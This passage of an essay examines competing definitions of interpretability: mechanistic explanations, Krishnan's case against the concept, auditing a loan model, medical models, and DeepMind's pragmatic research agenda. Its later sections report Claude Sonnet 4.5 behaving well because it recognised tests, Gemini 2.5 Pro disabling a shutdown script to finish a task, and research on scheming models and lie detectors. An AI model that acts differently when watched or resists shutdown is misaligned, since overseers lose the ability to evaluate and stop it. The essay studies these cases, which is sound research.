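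Their networks were tiny, and they acknowledged that large language models might be different. Later work suggests that the problem persists in some form. Yavuz used questions that need two steps. For example, the answer to one question is Scar, but the model must identify Simba first. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, across three models with about one to two billion parameters, the model then preferred the first-step answer, such as Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to switch the answer. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

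These subsets may produce the same effect through the same mechanism, so they aren't necessarily rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this view. In language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a circuit-finding algorithm returned different circuits when the inputs varied, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable. Finding a second group of neurons that can change the answer undermines the claim that the model computes the answer in the first group, but not the claim that the first group can change it.

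Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict and control a model may not need a unique explanation. This view gained ground in 2025 as some researchers turned to measurable goals. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one at every layer. They draw on an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if a theory far from the truth made very successful predictions. By this argument, an explanation that predicts a network's activations at each layer and survives interventions is probably close to the one the network contains.

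This is a reasonable argument for trusting a successful explanation, but a poor argument that the explanation is unique, because two incompatible explanations can be equally successful. For example, Méloux and colleagues mention two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that matching every activation is a stricter test than the one Méloux and colleagues applied, since most of their circuits leave out parts of the network. The stricter test would rule out many of the 45,000 explanations, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

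### Understandable to whom?

Mechanistic interpretability has reduced the ambiguity that Lipton complained about. A claim about an induction head clearly refers to a particular computation, and researchers can test it by changing the network. But the term "mechanistic" is no clearer than "interpretability", having acquired four meanings within four years.

Even a strict definition of "mechanistic" leaves "interpretability" undefined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that every network has a trivial explanation for any output, the full record of its arithmetic, which they dismiss as neither concise nor illuminating. But this record describes the model itself, consists of operations that really took place, has no gaps, and would be easy to refute if a step were wrong. It therefore appears to meet all four conditions for a mechanistic explanation, although for a large network no person could follow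 it. To exclude it, they need some standard of what people can understand, which is the issue behind Lipton's question about simulatability.

They accept that this standard varies, because the best explanation depends on its purpose and on the concepts a person already has. Someone who wants a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They also conjecture, without trying to prove it, that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. If large networks rely heavily on concepts that no human can grasp, researchers could identify every mechanism correctly and still have nothing that anyone would call interpretable.

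## Would it be better to drop the word and pursue the goals directly?

If researchers can't agree on what "interpretability" means, they could stop treating it as a goal and work directly on whatever they wanted it for. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued for this in *Against Interpretability* (2020), on the grounds that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms and that people usually want interpretability only as a means to something else.

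### No way to check a definition

Krishnan objected that the common definition of an interpretable system, one that its users can understand, doesn't explain what "understand" means for an algorithm. Pedeferri (2021), who summarised Krishnan's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists three things a user might have to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. A doctor can understand the pneumonia card's predictions and workings, but no good reason justifies taking off a point for asthma when deciding whom to admit.

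Krishnan argued that nobody can assess whether a technical feature formally defines interpretability, because nobody has an adequate account of what the definition is meant to capture. Suppose a researcher proposes that a model is interpretable if it has at most seven terms. Anyone can count the terms, but judging whether the definition is right requires such an account.

Krishnan's objection goes a little too far, because people can test a definition on clear cases without being able to say what those cases have in common. Any definition that rated ResNet, with its 50 million parameters, as more interpretable than the pneumonia card would be wrong. Before anyone had a theory of temperature, people could reject a thermometer that showed ice as hotter than boiling water. But clear cases only rule out bad definitions. They don't help us choose between Muggleton and colleagues' measure, which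 is how accurately people classify cases from memory, and Barbiero and colleagues' formal conditions. The objection still holds where such definitions disagree.

### Neurons and reasons

Krishnan argued that tracing how an algorithm reached its output gives a causal explanation but not a justification. She compared it to asking people why they gave a particular answer and hearing how their neurons were firing. If a loan officer explained a refusal that way, the account could be complete and true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the refusal was right. It would help to hear that the applicant's debts already take up half his income. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan's remark that the causal process in a neural network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations".

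*Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes a university seminar that used this distinction to read two recent technical papers on the internal representations of language models. The distinction is useful for reading such papers because a method can locate where a model stores a fact without giving anyone a reason to accept the model's answer.

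The actual cause of a decision can still undermine its justification. As in Lipton's college admissions example, a respectable reason may not be the real one. A bank might cite an applicant's debts when its model would have refused him because of his postcode even if he had no debts. To discover this, someone has to investigate what the model responds to, though not necessarily by tracing the computation inside the network.

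### Auditing a loan model

Krishnan also argued that interpretability is often a means to an end, such as justification or non-discrimination. Treating it as the problem itself, she wrote, "artificially constrains the solution space", because it is only one possible solution.

Non-discrimination is a good test of this argument. Suppose a regulator suspects that a bank's neural network discriminates against group B. The regulator collects the network's decisions and the repayment records instead of trying to interpret the network. The numbers are invented.

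| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) |
| Approved borrowers who failed to repay | 60 (10%) | 21 (5%) |

The audit shows how much less often the model approves group B. A regulator can audit any kind of model, including a secret one, and repeat the audit every month. An audit can also reveal problems that people would miss when reading the model. If the bank published a five-line scoring system that never mentioned group, the system might look harmless even though a line about postcodes excluded most of group B.

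The repayment figures are harder to interpret. Group B's borrowers fail to repay half as often, which suggests that the bank demands more of them. But two quite different models could have produced the table:

- One model approves everyone whose risk of not repaying is under 20%. Group A has 300 applicants with a risk of 5% and 300 with a risk of 15%, which leads to 15 + 45 = 60 failures. Group B has 420 applicants with a risk of 5%, which leads to 21 failures, and the rest of the group is above 20%.
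- The other model has a stricter limit for group B. That group also includes 180 applicants with a risk of 15%, and the model refuses them all while approving the same kind of applicant in group A.

The regulator can't use the table to tell these apart, because people who never got a loan have no repayment record. Reading the network wouldn't supply that record either. The bank could supply it by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Krishnan thought people overlook this kind of solution when they focus on interpretability.

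The regulator could also run the model on altered applications. Suppose 150 of the 580 refused applicants in group B would get a loan if the regulator changed only their postcode, to one from a mostly group A area. The postcode then made the difference for those 150 people. LIME also works by altering inputs and recording the results, so some people would call this test a kind of interpretation. The regulator doesn't need to decide whether it is, because the bank would have to show that using postcodes is acceptable either way.

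The audit can't detect discrimination against a group that nobody thought to compare. If the model treats people returning from parental leave badly, the regulator will find out only if the records identify those people and someone checks. Checking every combination isn't practical, since 20 yes-or-no facts define more than a million groups. The table also doesn't give refused applicants a reason.

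### When nobody knows what to test

Krishnan recommended restating the discussion in terms of goals "where possible". Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that people need interpretability when they can't fully specify the goal, which suggests that restating it this way isn't possible in those cases.

An audit can find problems that someone has already described, while reading a model gives people a chance of noticing others. For example, an audit of the pneumonia card against the hospital's records would find nothing wrong with the minus sign for asthma, but a doctor who read the card might object to it.

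Erasmus and colleagues find it compelling that problems with opaque models have solutions other than interpretability, but they think researchers should still try to define the term, particularly when so many people confuse it with explainability and understandability. Krishnan could agree, since according to Pedeferri she wrote that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". The remaining disagreement is about whether a definition is worth the effort. Regulators have less choice, because the EU's AI Act requires organisations to be able to interpret the output of high-risk systems.

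### Judging opacity by its purposes

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, starts from a position similar to Krishnan's but recommends interpretable models for medicine. Doctors accept drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and few clinicians can explain how an ultrasound machine works. Grote asks why opaque models should be different, and answers that opacity is a problem when it gets in the way of a purpose. In clinical medicine, the main purposes are making sure a model works outside its training conditions and helping doctors make good decisions with it.

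Grote argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new conditions. Developers could instead train the model on data varied enough to cover most of the conditions in which it will be used, or remove misleading cues from the data. But medical datasets tend to be small, privacy rules restrict sharing, and there are usually too many misleading cues to remove. In one study, models detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the images or the position of patients' shoulders. Testing them on more X-rays with the same cues would not have exposed the problem.

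The philosopher Alex John London proposes evaluating medical models as regulators evaluate drugs, preferably in randomised trials, whether or not anyone understands them. Grote agrees that researchers should measure patients' health and not just a model's accuracy. But drug trials are a better guide to results elsewhere than trials of models are, because a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. A model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but in Thailand poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. A good average result also doesn't help a doctor decide when to overrule the model.

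Grote therefore favours networks with understandable parts built in. One such network compares a lesion on a breast scan with typical cases and highlights the relevant area. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote acknowledges that researchers still don't know whether such models reduce diagnostic errors or how much accuracy they lose compared with unrestricted networks. Grote also cites the apartment experiments, in which people struggled to notice errors even in a simple model.

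### Measurable tasks instead of full understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made a similar move. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering of neural networks. They recommend choosing a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, even ones that don't look inside the model. Asked whether this is still mechanistic interpretability, they answer no and add, "Semantics are unimportant here". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working this way.

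Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Although Anthropic's researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, they used two contrasting prompts to find a pattern in its activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may not be 8%, because changing the activations might have affected behaviour in other ways. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

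In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

The team made the change partly because progress had been disappointing. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately a few active components could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant in practice. The team learned more from trying the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The autoencoders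 were more useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

### Critics of the pragmatic approach

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends trying to understand networks fully. A model that is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, may behave just like an honest one, so researchers may need to know what happens inside it. Future systems will also probably differ from today's, and if people don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao adds that researchers can measure progress toward full understanding, for example by disabling everything outside a supposed circuit to see whether the model still performs.

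Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these measures. A reader of the essay replied that AI systems contain too much detail for any person to understand fully, and asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if researchers settle for good partial arguments instead.

A method can succeed at a proxy task without achieving the real goal. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and would then miss real deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could mislead them. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the approach but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

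Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. To rule these out, researchers need to know something about why the method worked. This is a good reason to keep studying mechanisms, but it doesn't require a complete account of the network. For example, researchers could find the lie detector's flaw by testing it on lies that the model never announces.

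The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different complaint, that researchers who study a model's internals do extra work and then have to compete on the same task with simpler methods that ignore the internals. Projects that teach people something about the model but don't improve the score will tend to disappear. This is a reasonable worry about incentives, but a proxy task can also measure understanding. Nanda and colleagues cite an exercise in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it.

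### Which goals need an understanding of the model?

People can measure good prediction and equal treatment of known groups directly, so they don't need the concept of interpretability to pursue those goals. Trust is less straightforward. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that interacting with a system as a black box is both necessary and sufficient. That is plausible if trust means willingness to rely on a system. But doctors who had tried the pneumonia card on thousands of past patients might reasonably have trusted it, and they would still have sent asthmatic patients home.

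A bank can justify its lending rule by showing that the rule predicts repayment and uses only acceptable facts, without tracing the computation inside a network. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know more, including which facts determined the decision. The bank can sometimes find this out by changing details in the application and checking whether the decision changes. Asking which facts determined a decision is clearer than asking for an interpretable model.

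People can sometimes test a model in new conditions before relying on it, as when a hospital tries one on its own patients, but they can't test it in conditions they haven't foreseen. Understanding a model is most valuable for such conditions, for faults that nobody has thought to look for, and for models that behave differently when they detect a test. In science, understanding is often the goal itself, and in those cases pursuing the goal directly means seeking understanding.

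Even then, developers can often replace the word with a task. A hospital could plant faults in a model and count how many its doctors find, much as researchers did with the hidden goal. But testers can only plant kinds of faults they have already thought of, so a good result would be weaker evidence that doctors would notice an unexpected one like the asthma rule.
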